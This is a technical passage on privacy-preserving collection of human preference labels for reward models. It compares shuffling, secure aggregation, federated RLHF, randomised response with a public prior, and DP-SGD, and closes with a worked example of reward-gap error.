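Feldman and colleagues report that Apple and Google used this kind of analysis in their private statistics on exposure notifications. Shuffling suits those statistics better than it suits most preference data. A reward model usually learns from thousands of pairs with one or two labels each, and the developer needs to know which pair each label belongs to, so the shuffler can mix a user's report only with other reports about the same pair. If she was the only user who saw that pair and the developer knows this, shuffling adds no protection.

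### Adding up reports without reading them

Secure aggregation shows the developer only a total. Suppose a vote for A counts as 1 and a vote for B as 0. To report a vote for A, a phone could send 5,318 to one server and −5,317 to another. Each server adds up the numbers it receives, and the two sums together give the number of votes for A. Neither server can read a single vote unless the two share the individual numbers they received. In a real system the numbers come from a fixed range and wrap around at the end, so each one looks completely random.

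An exact total can still expose a user's vote, because a developer who knew the other 9,999 votes could subtract them. The phones therefore have to add some noise, for example by using randomised response with a large ε. Feldman and colleagues note that their guarantee covers anything computed from shuffled reports, including a sum.

The same technique can add up gradients for a reward model, so users don't all have to compare the same pairs. Each phone would clip its gradient and add a little noise, and these small amounts would add up to the noise DP-SGD requires. In principle, the reward model would be nearly as accurate as one trained by a trusted developer, without anyone seeing a true label.

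Federated learning, in which devices train on their own data and send only model updates, partly protects preferences. In *Towards Federated RLHF with Aggregated Client Preference for LLMs* (2024), clients train a shared model that picks the better of two answers. In each of 500 rounds, 5 or 10 clients train the model on their own preferences for 30 steps. *FedRLHF* (Fan, Tan and colleagues, 2025) keeps the rewards on each client and shares updates to the language model instead. In *APPA* (2026), the server sends new answers to groups of users, and each group returns scores from its own preference model.

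Keeping a label on the phone isn't enough to hide it in any of these arrangements. With a linear reward model, the developer knows the features of both answers, and the gradient from one comparison points one way if the user chose A and the opposite way if she chose B. A server that received this update could therefore infer her choice. Longer local training makes this harder but doesn't guarantee that the choice stays hidden. Fan and colleagues say that applications needing formal guarantees could add differential privacy to their method.

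### Letting a public model guess first

Ghazi and colleagues also improve the randomiser itself. In randomised response with a prior, a public model first estimates how likely each label is. The phone then considers only the k most likely labels. If the true label is among them, it applies randomised response to those k, and otherwise it picks one of the k at random. It chooses k to make

e^ε/(e^ε + k − 1) × (total probability of the k likeliest labels)

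as large as possible. This is the chance that the report is correct, and Ghazi and colleagues prove that no other ε-private method does better on that measure.

Suppose a user picks a favourite from eight answers at ε = 1. The public model gives two of them probabilities of 45% and 35% and splits the remaining 20% among the other six. Ordinary randomised response reports the true favourite 28% of the time. With the public model's probabilities as a prior, the phone sets k = 2 and reports the true favourite 58% of the time.

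With only two possible answers, the method either is ordinary randomised response (k = 2) or sends the public model's guess whatever the user picked (k = 1). Ordinary randomised response is right 73% of the time at ε = 1. If the public model is 80% sure of A, the phone therefore chooses k = 1 and sends A. The report is then right more often, but the developer learns nothing from it.

Accuracy is a sensible target for classifying photographs, since most have one right label. But a reward model has to learn how many people disagree with the likely answer, and this method discards those people's labels. Ghazi and colleagues also train in stages, using a model fitted to the first reports as the prior for the next batch. For preferences between two answers, an early model's confident mistakes would then go uncorrected, as can happen with PROPS.

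It works better if the phone randomises the label as usual and the developer uses the public model, either as the starting point for the reward model or as a prior. If the public model gives A a probability of 80% and the phone reports B at ε = 1, Bayes' rule lowers the probability that the user chose A to 60%.

### A worked choice

Suppose a developer has 20,000 users who have each compared ten pairs of answers to stock prompts, and wants a total privacy budget of ε = 1 for each user. If the users don't trust the developer, each user's phone should choose one of the ten labels at random, randomise it at ε = 1, and send only that. If the users do trust the developer, it can collect all 200,000 true labels and add noise to the gradients, treating each user's ten comparisons as one record.

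The table gives the typical error in a reward gap for a linear reward model. It assumes that 70% of people prefer the better answer in every pair, which means a true gap of 0.85, and that the features vary equally in all directions. The figures for noisy gradients use a δ of one in a million. They are rough because they assume one noisy step close to the solution, and real training would need more steps.

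| Method | 20 features | 2,049 features |
|---|---|---|
| One flipped label per user | 0.16 | 1.6 |
| All true labels, noisy gradients | 0.05 | 4 |
| All true labels, no privacy | 0.02 | 0.2 |

With 20 features, trusting the developer gives less than a third of the error that flipping labels does, and flipping labels would need about 12 times as many users to match it. With 2,049 features, flipping labels gives the lower error, because the developer has to add noise to every weight, while a phone randomises only one bit. Cho and Sun's error bound seems to rise more slowly with the number of weights, but it treats as fixed a measure of how much the features vary in their weakest direction, and that measure has to shrink as the number of features grows.

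Ghazi and colleagues prove that if only the labels need protection, the error in convex problems doesn't have to grow with the number of weights. So if the reward model is large and the prompts are public, even a trusted developer may do better by flipping labels on their own server. Neither private method would be usable with 2,049 features here, since both errors are larger than the gap. Real features vary much more in some directions than in others, which is probably why Cho and Sun's layer learned as much as it did.

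This developer should therefore reduce the number of features first. With stock prompts, this doesn't reduce privacy, because the texts are public and the developer can find the 20 most useful directions without looking at any labels. The developer should then use flipped labels and the noise-aware loss if users don't trust the developer, and DP-SGD if they do.

If users had typed the prompts themselves, a trusted developer could still use DP-SGD or synthetic data, with part of the privacy budget used to choose features. For users who don't trust the developer, flipping the label would no longer be enough. Their prompts would have to stay on their phones, and only noisy, securely aggregated updates could be sent out. This works only if the assistant answering the prompts also runs on the phone.
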